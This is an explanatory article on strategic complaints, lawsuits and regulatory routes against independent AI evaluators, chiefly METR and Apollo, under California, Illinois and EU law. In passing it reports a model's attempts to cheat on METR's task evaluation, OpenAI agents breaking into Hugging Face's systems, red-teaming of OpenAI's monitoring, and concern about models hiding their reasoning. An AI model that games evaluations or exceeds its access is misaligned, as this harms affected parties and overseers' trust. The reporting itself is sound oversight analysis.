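# Strategic complaints and lawsuits against independent evaluators of AI systems

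## Evaluators of AI systems and the complaints they can face

An independent evaluator of AI systems is a person or organization outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. Evaluators publish at least some of their findings, and a bad result can embarrass a developer, delay a product or give a regulator grounds to act. The developer, a rival or a campaigner can respond with a complaint to a regulator, a lawsuit, a subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony) or a public accusation of bias.

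A complaint or lawsuit against an evaluator may expose poor work. It may also force a competent evaluator to pay legal fees and spend weeks of staff time responding. A strategic complaint is a complaint or legal action that benefits the filer by imposing this burden, even if no court or regulator ever upholds it. The best-known form in the courts is the strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP), whose main effect is to punish or deter speech on a public matter.

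The problem is older than AI. Manufacturers have sued magazines that tested their products. It became more pressing for AI evaluators in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the move. CNBC (2026) reported in October that evaluators had occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry as recently as August.

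### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Most of the well-known evaluators are contracted evaluators, which sign an agreement with a developer in exchange for access to unreleased models or internal records. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, measures how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own, and studies whether a developer would notice if its agents misbehaved. In an exercise METR published in October 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies behaviors such as deception and manipulation.

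METR relies mainly on donations. It states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free tokens (the units developers use to meter model use) from the companies whose models it tests. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Hiring has not kept pace, and CNBC put the full-time staff at fewer than 50 in October 2026. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, had earlier told Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than money. At that time it had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard.

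Apollo has taken a more commercial path. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and that it had raised a seed round from investors. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance and research work. Apollo also sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents, and prioritizes customers at the frontier of building or using such agents. Some of those customers could be the same companies whose models it evaluates, so critics could accuse it of bias. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists three people in San Francisco, with a goal of more than ten by the end of the year. In November, Apollo agreed to send a team of six into OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

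Transluce is taking no payment for its six-week pilot at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Other evaluators do take developers' money. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers every outside assessor payment that never depends on the results, and that some decline it. Anthropic directly pays Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but argues that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Vals AI, a for-profit maker of benchmarks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

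These sums are large for evaluators but small for developers, the biggest of which have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. A single engagement can occupy a sizable share of an evaluator's staff. Anthropic has given six METR researchers access comparable to that of its employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. By CNBC's count, those six are more than a tenth of METR's staff.

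Most legally required auditing of AI developers has yet to begin. An auditor here means an evaluator who checks a developer against a stated standard or law and issues a formal report. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Starting January 1, 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Developers will therefore hire their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits. California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, created a state registry for AI auditors.

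Uninvited researchers test a system without a contract or the developer's permission. They rely on their own grants or salaries and on whatever access an ordinary customer has. One organization can evaluate some models with the developer's involvement and others without it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a list of model evaluations that labels those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "Partnership" and the June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement".

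### The actions open against them

An evaluator's legal exposure depends largely on what it has signed or registered for. For example, a misconduct report is a complaint to the body that registers or licenses an auditor, so only an auditor on a public register can face one.

| Action | Who can bring it | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct report | Whoever the statute allows, which may include the audited company, a rival auditor or a member of the public | Registered or licensed auditors |
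| Lawsuit, for example for defamation | Anyone who claims a legal injury, most obviously the developer | Any evaluator |
| Subpoena | A party to a lawsuit, or a public body with investigative powers | Any evaluator, including one that is not a party to the suit |
| Breach-of-contract claim | The other party to the contract, usually the developer | Contracted evaluators and auditors, and uninvited researchers who accepted a product's terms of service |
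| Public allegation of bias | Anyone | Any evaluator |

Contracted evaluators can face claims for breach of contract because they agree to terms that restrict what they can publish. The excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 from its agreements with assessors require them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. The excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself as confidential. An evaluator that published an alarming finding about an unreleased model without approval would risk a claim for breach, even if the finding was accurate.

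OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic has waived any right to block METR's assessments, apart from requests to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but evaluators who carry out its narrowest reviews still need permission to publish.

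An evaluator can reduce the risk of a well-founded claim that it breached confidentiality by limiting who has access to confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Such limits do little to protect against a claim meant to stop an authorized researcher from publishing.

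Critics can publicly accuse an evaluator of bias without having a contract with it or going to court. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, had publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. The charge has some basis. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. A judge can dismiss a bad lawsuit, but METR has no forum for settling this allegation, so it can only publish its conflict-of-interest policy and list of funders and hope that people read them.

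### Merit and motive

Whether a complaint is correct and why somebody filed it are separate questions. Two of METR's own disclosures help illustrate this. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and had later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published both figures and said neither was robust.

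The complaints in the table below are invented. The facts behind them are real.

| | The filer wants a fault corrected | The filer wants METR to bear the burden |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint is correct | A developer that shares secrets with METR reports the stolen key because it worries about its own data | A developer that has just had a poor evaluation reports the stolen key to discredit METR |
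| The complaint is wrong | A reader notices the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, misses the explanation and reports METR for manipulating results | A developer that has read the explanation makes the same accusation, and demands all of METR's working papers, the week before a launch |

The developer's report of the stolen key is accurate even though the developer holds a grudge. A regulator that dismissed the report because of that motive would lose true information about the auditor's security, and self-interested parties often know where to look for such problems. Whether the stolen key amounts to misconduct is a separate question, and the answer does not depend on who raised it.

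A critic's motive is also hard for outsiders to judge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI's new assessors had limited access and that OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of their teams. The article disclosed that the magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. A reader could suspect that the lawsuit motivated the objection, though nothing in the article shows that it did. Whatever the motive, the objection is accurate for Transluce, whose announcement acknowledges that its access is not "employee-level" and that OpenAI must approve its embedded staff.

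### The filer's calculation

A simple inequality captures when filing is worthwhile to the person who files. It pays when

pV + D > C + qS

Here p is the chance that the complaint succeeds, and V is what success is worth to the filer. D is the value to the filer of the burden itself, such as a delayed report or a distracted research team. C is the cost of filing, q is the chance that a court or regulator sanctions the filer, and S is the size of the sanction. The complaint is strategic when D alone exceeds C + qS, since the filer would then come out ahead even with no chance of winning. A complaint can be strategic even when p is high, because a filer with a strong case can also benefit from the burden.

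For example, if D is $50,000, C is $2,000, S is $100,000 and p is zero, filing is profitable when $50,000 is more than $2,000 plus q times $100,000, meaning when q is below 48%. A regulator that relied on this penalty alone would have to sanction almost half of all such complaints to make them unprofitable.

A figure of $50,000 for D seems plausible, since a researcher's month costs about $42,000 at the top salary METR has advertised. D measures the filer's gain, which can differ a good deal from the evaluator's loss, but for a developer with a major launch at stake, distracting a key researcher for a month could easily be worth more than the salary. METR can use its $71 million to hire lawyers, but if Barnes is right about the shortage of talent, it cannot easily replace the researcher who has to work with them. Delay is worth even more to the filer when the evaluator has access for only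 a fixed period. If Transluce lost two weeks of a six-week pilot to answering a legal demand, it would lose a third of its time inside OpenAI.

A heavier penalty would do more to deter strategic filers, but honest filers face it too. Suppose a former employee of an audited company believes that the auditor missed a serious fault. She gains nothing from the burden, so D is zero. She puts her chance of success at one half and values success at $20,000, so pV is $10,000. With the same filing cost and penalty as the strategic filer, she does not file if her risk of a sanction is above 8%. Doubling the penalty to $200,000 halves her limit to 4% and the strategic filer's to 24%, so the ratio between them stays at six to one. A penalty of any size can therefore stop the strategic filer and spare the honest one only if the strategic filer is more than six times as likely to be sanctioned.

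A rule that penalizes everyone who loses cannot stop the strategic filer without also stopping the honest one. The strategic filer has no case and always loses, while the honest filer loses half the time, so the strategic filer is only twice as likely to pay the penalty. Stopping the strategic filer takes a penalty above $48,000, but the honest filer gives up at any penalty above $16,000. Other numbers would change these thresholds, but a penalty for losing falls hardest on honest people with uncertain cases, and outsiders reporting on an auditor's confidential work will usually be uncertain. A penalty only for bad faith works better in principle, but it requires the authority to judge motive from only indirect signs, such as timing or the breadth of a demand.

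Early screening lowers D instead. If an official reads each complaint before the evaluator has to respond, and drops the empty ones, an empty complaint creates much less work for the evaluator. If D falls below the $2,000 filing cost, an empty complaint is no longer worth filing, even without a sanction. The former employee's calculation stays the same as long as the screener recognizes sound complaints. If the screener wrongly rejects some of them, the former employee may well still file, but the public loses whatever the rejected complaints would have revealed. Screening also doesn't reduce the part of D that comes from publicity, because a filer can announce a complaint to the press on the day of filing and get coverage before an official has read it.

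The terms vary by action. A public allegation costs almost nothing and rarely brings a sanction, so even a small D makes it worthwhile. A lawsuit is expensive to file, but it can make D very large through discovery, the stage at which US litigants must hand over documents and answer questions. For a company already in litigation, one more subpoena adds little to C.

### The search for direct cases

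A news search on December 4, 2026 found no lawsuit by an AI developer against a safety evaluator. The search did not separately cover complaints to regulators, so it could have missed a formal complaint that drew no press attention.

One likely reason for the absence is that a developer that dislikes a report can instead decline to renew the contract, or offer less access next time, at almost no cost and with no risk of sanction. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's side of this to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" The threat matters less to a researcher who never had a contract, or who is testing a model that anyone can download. It may also weaken once the law requires audits, since a developer could change auditors but could not do without one. Formal complaints could then become more attractive.

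The lawsuits that did appear in the news were against AI developers, not evaluators. In September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. On November 12 a coalition of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to try to stop them from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. California's attorney general also sued OpenAI that month and cited the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

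Evaluators are not defendants in these cases, but they may still have to provide evidence. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face breach. The September complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part, the same figure as in their published findings. Either side could subpoena the investigators' notes, and the work of responding would fall first on those three people.

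## Complaint routes in California and European AI law

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that made California the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and a website where people can report them for misconduct. SB 813 lets auditors with demonstrated expertise seek a voluntary credential as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Many companies already hire outside auditors voluntarily, according to CIO Dive, and other laws will require some to do so. SB 1119, which Newsom signed the next day, requires independent child safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next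 Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### The rules an auditor can break

A misconduct report threatens an auditor only if it points to a rule that the auditor may have broken. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted statute, Chapter 178 of California's 2026 laws. The Government Operations Agency will run a registry of AI auditors, and from January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A covered AI audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model that are necessary to comply with state law.

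To register, an auditor submits its contact details, a list of the California laws it audits against and a written procedure that names the standards it applies. The agency publishes this information. The auditor must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist. It may not audit its own work. It also may not accept a client if it has an interest or relationship likely to impair its objectivity, although reasonable payment for the audit does not disqualify it. It may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Its report must give the client the evidence, the deficiencies and the limitations of the audit, including any material gaps in the access it had. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least 10 years.

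An official can check compliance with some of these rules in an afternoon, for example by using employment records to see whether a tester worked for the client nine months ago. Other rules, such as the duty to plan and conduct an audit objectively and impartially, require judgment. A filer who wants to burden an auditor would do better to allege a breach of that duty, because an official can't rule one out without examining how the auditor reached its conclusions.

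The legislature dropped some rules from the bill before enacting it. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a draft that banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, and from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing an audit. The enacted text has no specific ban on misrepresentation. It forbids people working on an audit to seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way, but they may join the client the day after it ends. The statute permits the agency to adopt a stricter standard, but unless it does, a report about such a move would probably fail.

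### From report to removal

A report passes through up to five steps.

1. A natural person submits it through the agency's website. The statute does not require the filer to live in California, to have any connection with the audit or to attach evidence.
2. The agency keeps the report for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus 10 years, and shares it with other state agencies where enforcement requires.
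3. If the report alleges a violation of AB 1405, the agency "may investigate" and obtain the information it reasonably needs to decide whether the auditor broke the law.
4. If the auditor did, the agency has grounds to remove it from the registry and to refer it to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority.
5. Before removing the auditor, the agency must give it written notice of the reasons and a reasonable opportunity to cure the violation or contest the removal.

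Only a natural person can file, so a developer company cannot file in its own name, but any of its employees can. Lawmakers expected audited companies to use the route. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) described it as a way for "audited entities" to report auditors, and noted that the bill did not explain how the agency would handle the reports. At that stage, the bill only required the agency to store them. Amendments first provided for sharing the reports with other agencies, and later added the power to investigate and remove auditors.

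The word "may" in step 3 lets the agency drop an empty report before the auditor has spent any time on it. But the statute contains no criteria for doing so, and an honest complainant has no right to a reply, reasons or an appeal if the agency does nothing.

The agency must notify an auditor before removal, but the statute does not require notice before an investigation or a referral to the Attorney General. An auditor could therefore first learn the details of an accusation when officials ask for its records.

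Removal is a severe penalty because an auditor off the registry can no longer do covered audits in California. AB 1405 has no fine, reprimand or temporary suspension for lesser faults, so the agency may hesitate to act on a real but modest fault, although the chance to cure gives it some flexibility. The lack of a suspension power does protect auditors from strategic complaints, because they can keep working during an investigation.

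AB 1405 treats accountants differently. A licensed accountant or accounting firm that complies with its profession's standards automatically satisfies the law's rules on independence and report content. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it must notify the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy in writing. The Board must then investigate under its existing procedures and report its findings to the agency.

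The agency's general power to investigate applies "except as provided" in the clause on accountants, but that clause takes effect only once the agency has determined that there was a violation. The statute does not explain how the agency would determine this without investigating. If the agency investigates, an accountant could face two inquiries into the same report. If it relies on the report alone, it may send the Board weak cases that the Board cannot ignore. An accountant could apparently also lose its registration, because the clause on removal covers every registered auditor.

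### Gaps in the statute

In the earlier inequality, C is the time it takes to fill in an online form, and qS is close to zero because AB 1405 itself sets no sanction. Almost any benefit from burdening an auditor would therefore make a report worthwhile. The size of that benefit depends on matters the statute leaves open.

AB 1405 does not require people who file reports to act in good faith. However, it forbids an auditor to stop its own employees from reporting it, or to retaliate afterward, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is breaking the law. Anyone can file a report without meeting this test, but the agency could use it to decide which reports to investigate. An official would then ask whether the filer had a reasonable basis for the claim, which is easier to judge than motive. Outsiders would find the test harder to pass than insiders because they rarely see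 the evidence behind an audit.

AB 1405 does not require the agency to publish misconduct reports or to keep them confidential. A filer may announce a report to the press. Others could request a copy under California's Public Records Act. That act exempts some investigation files, and AB 1405 does not settle whether the exemption would cover a report that the agency never investigated.

The rule on keeping reports makes no exception for reports that turn out to be false. If an auditor registers in 2029, receives a false report that year and stays on the registry for 20 years, the state will hold the report until 2059. Keeping weak reports for a long time is useful because five clients who independently describe the same fault are more persuasive than one. The agency could keep that benefit and limit the harm by recording the outcome beside each report.

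There are no deadlines for filing a report or for deciding one. A slow investigation could hurt an auditor's chances while it competes for contracts, and a slow agency could leave a well-founded report unanswered for years. Auditors have to keep their documents for only 10 years, so an auditor reported after that might no longer have the records it needs to defend itself.

AB 1405 has no penalty for knowingly filing a false report. An auditor would usually struggle to sue the filer, because California gives people broad legal immunity for what they tell public agencies. Leaving out a penalty is defensible, because the earlier calculation showed that one can easily deter honest filers too.

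An auditor may also find it hard to answer a report without revealing its client's secrets. The 2025 draft allowed auditors to disclose confidential information in response to an official inquiry, or to defend themselves in a legal proceeding brought by the client. CalMatters' text of the final law has no confidentiality clause, so the contract between auditor and developer will largely determine what the auditor may disclose. A developer could use the contract to restrict disclosure, and one of its employees could then file a report that the auditor cannot fully answer. The agency's power to obtain information may override such a contract, but the statute does not make this explicit.

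The agency could fill many of these gaps by regulation. AB 1405 allows it to adopt any regulations that are reasonably necessary for the law's purposes, through the state's usual notice-and-comment process. These could set deadlines, establish a test for opening an investigation and require filers to disclose who is paying them, but they could not shorten the period for keeping reports, because the statute fixes it. A fine for false reports would probably need a new law, since AB 1405 gives the agency power over auditors but not over the people who complain about them.

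The agency may have less time to write these rules than the statute allows. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved some of the deadlines in AB 1405 and SB 813 up by about a year, according to Mondaq. AB 1405 sets a deadline of January 1, 2029 for opening the reporting website, so the agency could open it in 2028 without a change in the law.

### Capability evaluations

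METR's estimate of a model's time horizon probably falls outside the definition of a covered AI audit, because it does not assess a developer's internal controls. METR would not have to register to publish such an estimate. If it never registered, a critic of its 270-hour figure could not report METR through the state's website.

METR and Redwood's exercise against OpenAI's monitoring system is much closer to being a covered AI audit. A monitoring system is an internal control. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer's framework relies on its monitoring system, that system is arguably necessary for compliance with state law, and an outside test of it could be a covered AI audit.

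The definition has no exception for voluntary or unpaid work. The 2025 draft applied only to audits that a state statute required, so it would have excluded voluntary ones. The enacted law limits the term "AI auditor" to someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party". That probably includes a firm that a developer hires but not an uninvited researcher working on her own study. It is less clear whether it includes a nonprofit that takes no fee from the developer and publishes its results for the public.

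If the agency reads the definition broadly, METR would have to register before running a similar exercise in 2029, and anyone could then file a report about it. A narrow reading would spare METR both burdens, but the public would have no official way to report a biased or careless test of a developer's safeguards.

Registration could also expose an evaluator's other work to complaints. The website will accept reports of misconduct "by a registered AI auditor", and the statute does not limit these reports to covered audits. Someone could therefore report a registered evaluator over a capability study unrelated to state law. Most of the rules of conduct apply only to covered audits, so the agency would have little reason to investigate, but it would still have to keep the report.

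### Three reports about one audit

Suppose that a 12-person firm called Alder, which is not an accounting firm, audits a developer called Northgate to check whether it follows the safety framework it published under SB 53. Both companies are invented. Alder finds one deficiency. Northgate promised to monitor all of its AI agents but did not monitor those on one internal research cluster. Northgate publishes a two-page summary of the audit, and three people report Alder to the state.

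The first, a Northgate engineer, reports that Alder's lead tester left Northgate nine months before the audit, after helping to build its monitoring system. Her manager suggested that she file because he or she resented the finding, but that motive does not affect what follows. Her report is correct and describes a clear violation of the 12-month rule. The agency confirms the dates from employment records and notifies Alder that it has grounds for removal. Alder offers to cure the violation by having another tester redo the work. If the second tester finds the same deficiency, Northgate has gained only a delay, and the audit is more credible than before.

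The engineer would be in a weaker position if she had acted against Northgate's wishes. AB 1405 prohibits an auditor from retaliating against its own employees, but it does not cover employees of the company it audits. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law or the protections in SB 53.

The second report comes from a consultant working for one of Alder's competitors, who claims in 60 pages that Alder's methods depart from recognized standards. He is wrong, and he doesn't mention who is paying him, because the statute doesn't require him to. An official can't dismiss the claim simply by looking up a standard, because Alder has to follow recognized standards only where suitable ones exist, and there may be none for monitoring AI agents. If the agency investigates and two of Alder's employees spend three weeks answering its questions, Alder loses six person-weeks, the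 equivalent of closing the whole firm for half a week. If the agency drops the report at once, Alder loses no staff time, but the competitor can still truthfully tell a prospective client that somebody has reported Alder to the state for misconduct.

The third filer is a campaigner who has read Northgate's summary. She thinks Alder was too lenient because it didn't warn that Northgate's model could help someone build a biological weapon. She is sincere and has nothing to gain from burdening Alder. But Alder's audit covered Northgate's compliance with its framework, not the model's knowledge of biology. Her report describes no violation, and an official could reasonably close it the same day.

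The audit could still have a serious fault that the campaigner cannot see. Suppose Northgate refused to give Alder the logs from two data centers, and Alder left this out of its account of the audit's limitations. The omission would violate AB 1405. The law requires Alder to give the full report only to Northgate, so the campaigner cannot tell what it contains. Officials would discover the omission only if they compared the report with Alder's records of what it had requested, and her complaint gives them no reason to do that. Screening out her complaint spares Alder an unnecessary inquiry into biological weapons, but it also leaves the omission undetected. Requiring auditors to publish the scope and limitations of each audit would help, because campaigners could then direct their complaints at faults that the agency has the power to correct.

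All three reports stay on file for the same length of time. A journalist who learned of them could accurately write that Alder had been reported for misconduct three times over a single audit, but readers would not know that only one report had merit.

### SB 813 and the Illinois audits

SB 813, enacted as Chapter 179 of California's 2026 laws, requires the Government Operations Agency to write procedures by January 1, 2028 for suspending or ending an auditor's designation as an IVO (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The procedures must account for failures to follow standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

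These grounds are easier to invoke than those in AB 1405 because a critic would only have to show that an IVO's conduct raised a reasonable question, not that the IVO had broken a rule. If METR held the designation, a developer could cite the theft of its API key as a lapse in cybersecurity. The text provides no public complaint route and does not guarantee an IVO a chance to fix the problem or contest a suspension, but the agency could add both to its procedures.

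An IVO also has less to lose than a registered auditor, because an IVO that loses its designation can remain on the AB 1405 registry and continue to do covered audits. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have applied most of the same grounds to the registration of every AI auditor, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final version applies them only to IVOs.

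Developers will have some influence over the procedures, because SB 813 requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers understand the systems that IVOs assess, but their employers may benefit from rules that make it easy to suspend a troublesome IVO. Evaluators have good reason to join these groups and ask for a right of reply.

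Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits, an obligation that California left out. According to a description by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the bill became law, auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need, and their reports must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest and explain the methods. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the full reports.

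The committee's account mentions no registry of auditors and no special route for complaints about them. Someone who distrusts an Illinois audit could write to the Attorney General, who can at least read the full report. Listing the auditor's staff and their conflicts of interest helps officials spot a biased team, but it also gives a hostile developer the names of people to accuse.

Illinois's SB 315 largely mirrors California's SB 53, and many developers will presumably use the same internal controls to comply with both. An audit of those controls for Illinois might therefore also count as a covered AI audit in California. The auditor would then have to register in California, where anyone could report it for work that Illinois required.

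### Notified bodies in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on notified bodies to certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices. Notified bodies are organizations that a member state authorizes to check products against EU law before they go on sale. Providers assess most other high-risk systems on the Act's list themselves. Notified bodies do not check general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which the European Commission's AI Office supervises. The Act's rules on challenging notified bodies would therefore not apply to METR's or Apollo's evaluations of frontier models, and are most useful as a template for how to treat auditors.

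Article 37 requires the Commission to investigate, where necessary, every case in which there are reasons to doubt that a notified body is competent or still meets its legal requirements. The authority that approved the body must supply relevant information on request, and the Commission must keep sensitive information confidential. If the Commission concludes that the body does not meet the requirements, it asks the member state to take corrective measures, which can include suspending or withdrawing the body's status. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can impose such measures itself.

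Article 37 gives a complainant no formal role. A rival or campaigner can send the Commission evidence, but its duty to investigate depends on whether there are reasons for doubt, whatever their source. That test should filter out baseless accusations without punishing the people who make them. The phrase "where necessary" still leaves the Commission some of the discretion that the California agency has.

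Article 44 separately covers disputes about results. When a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by the body's deadline. The body must give reasons, and its decisions must be open to appeal. The Article does not specify who hears the appeal or who besides the provider may bring one.

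AB 1405 has no equivalent to this appeal. If Northgate thinks Alder is honest and competent but has misread Northgate's logs, it cannot contest that one finding under the statute. It can argue with Alder, rely on its contract or find an employee willing to allege misconduct. An appeal would let a developer correct an error without attacking the auditor's right to practice. But a developer might appeal every unwelcome finding to cause delay, so the procedure would need its own firm deadlines.

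The EU rules on notified bodies, including Article 37, have applied since August 2, 2025. Appeals under Article 44 will probably stay rare until developers need certificates. EU amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

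### Objections in the California legislature

Industry groups opposed AB 1405 mainly because they considered it premature. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405* (2025), a letter from a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources. The group preferred impact assessments, which companies carry out on their own systems. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI later called the signed laws a step in the right direction but asked for federal requirements instead.

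Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had replied to the same argument in April 2025. They agreed that the field was young, but pointed to auditing firms that emerged after New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of hiring software. They also said that developers' testing of their own systems was just as unregulated. The complaint about professional conduct also supports a registry, because enforceable rules for auditors are part of the framework that the Alliance said was missing. In another letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups said that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct, and a misconduct report is one way to bring those about.

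Some objections may have led to changes. The opponents called the 2025 definition of an audit circular, because it covered only audits that state law required and no such law existed. The final definition avoids that problem, but its wider wording makes the position of voluntary evaluations uncertain. The opponents doubted that qualified auditors would exist by 2027, and the legislature moved the start date to 2029. The California Board of Accountancy warned of overlapping oversight, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The separate route for accountants only partly addresses that warning, because there is still a risk of two inquiries.

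The legislature kept the protections for auditors' employees despite an objection from TechNet and other industry groups. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) quotes their argument that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act and California's Labor Code already protect whistleblowers, and that a second set of rules could confuse them. The protections probably do overlap somewhat. But an auditor's employee is one of the few people who can know that a report hides a gap in the evidence, and an explicit protection may reassure one who is unsure whether the general laws apply.

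The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization came closest to addressing strategic complaints when its analysis warned that the bill's reporting and record-keeping rules could expose auditors to public scrutiny, or to discovery demands in lawsuits against their clients. SB 813 adds to that risk by making an audit under the state's standards relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. This gives plaintiffs a reason to discredit a favorable audit, and they could report the auditor first and then cite that report in court. The legislature nevertheless kept the 10-year record-keeping rule, and an auditor would need those records to disprove a false accusation.

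Auditors may also end up paying for the handling of complaints, because AB 1405 allows registration fees to cover the reasonable cost of running the program. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, the Government Operations Agency estimated in August 2025 that the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, including the management of complaints. The estimate predates the agency's power to investigate and remove auditors. If 50 registered auditors split the lower estimate equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, even if no one had ever complained about it.

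## Disclosure disputes between OpenAI and outside evaluators

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to how they dealt with outside safety organizations. Nobody filed a complaint against an evaluator, but the dispute could make it harder for METR and other outside evaluators to learn what happens inside OpenAI.

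### The dismissals

The dispute began with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact for METR. METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help analyze the logs. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in the Hindustan Times, Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. According to Mother Jones, the investigators got six days on site.

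Balesni was working on a related problem. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehavior. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would put less of this reasoning in writing. Balesni wrote a similar proposal, and says he shared it with Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him.

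On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI fired all three about a week later. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1.

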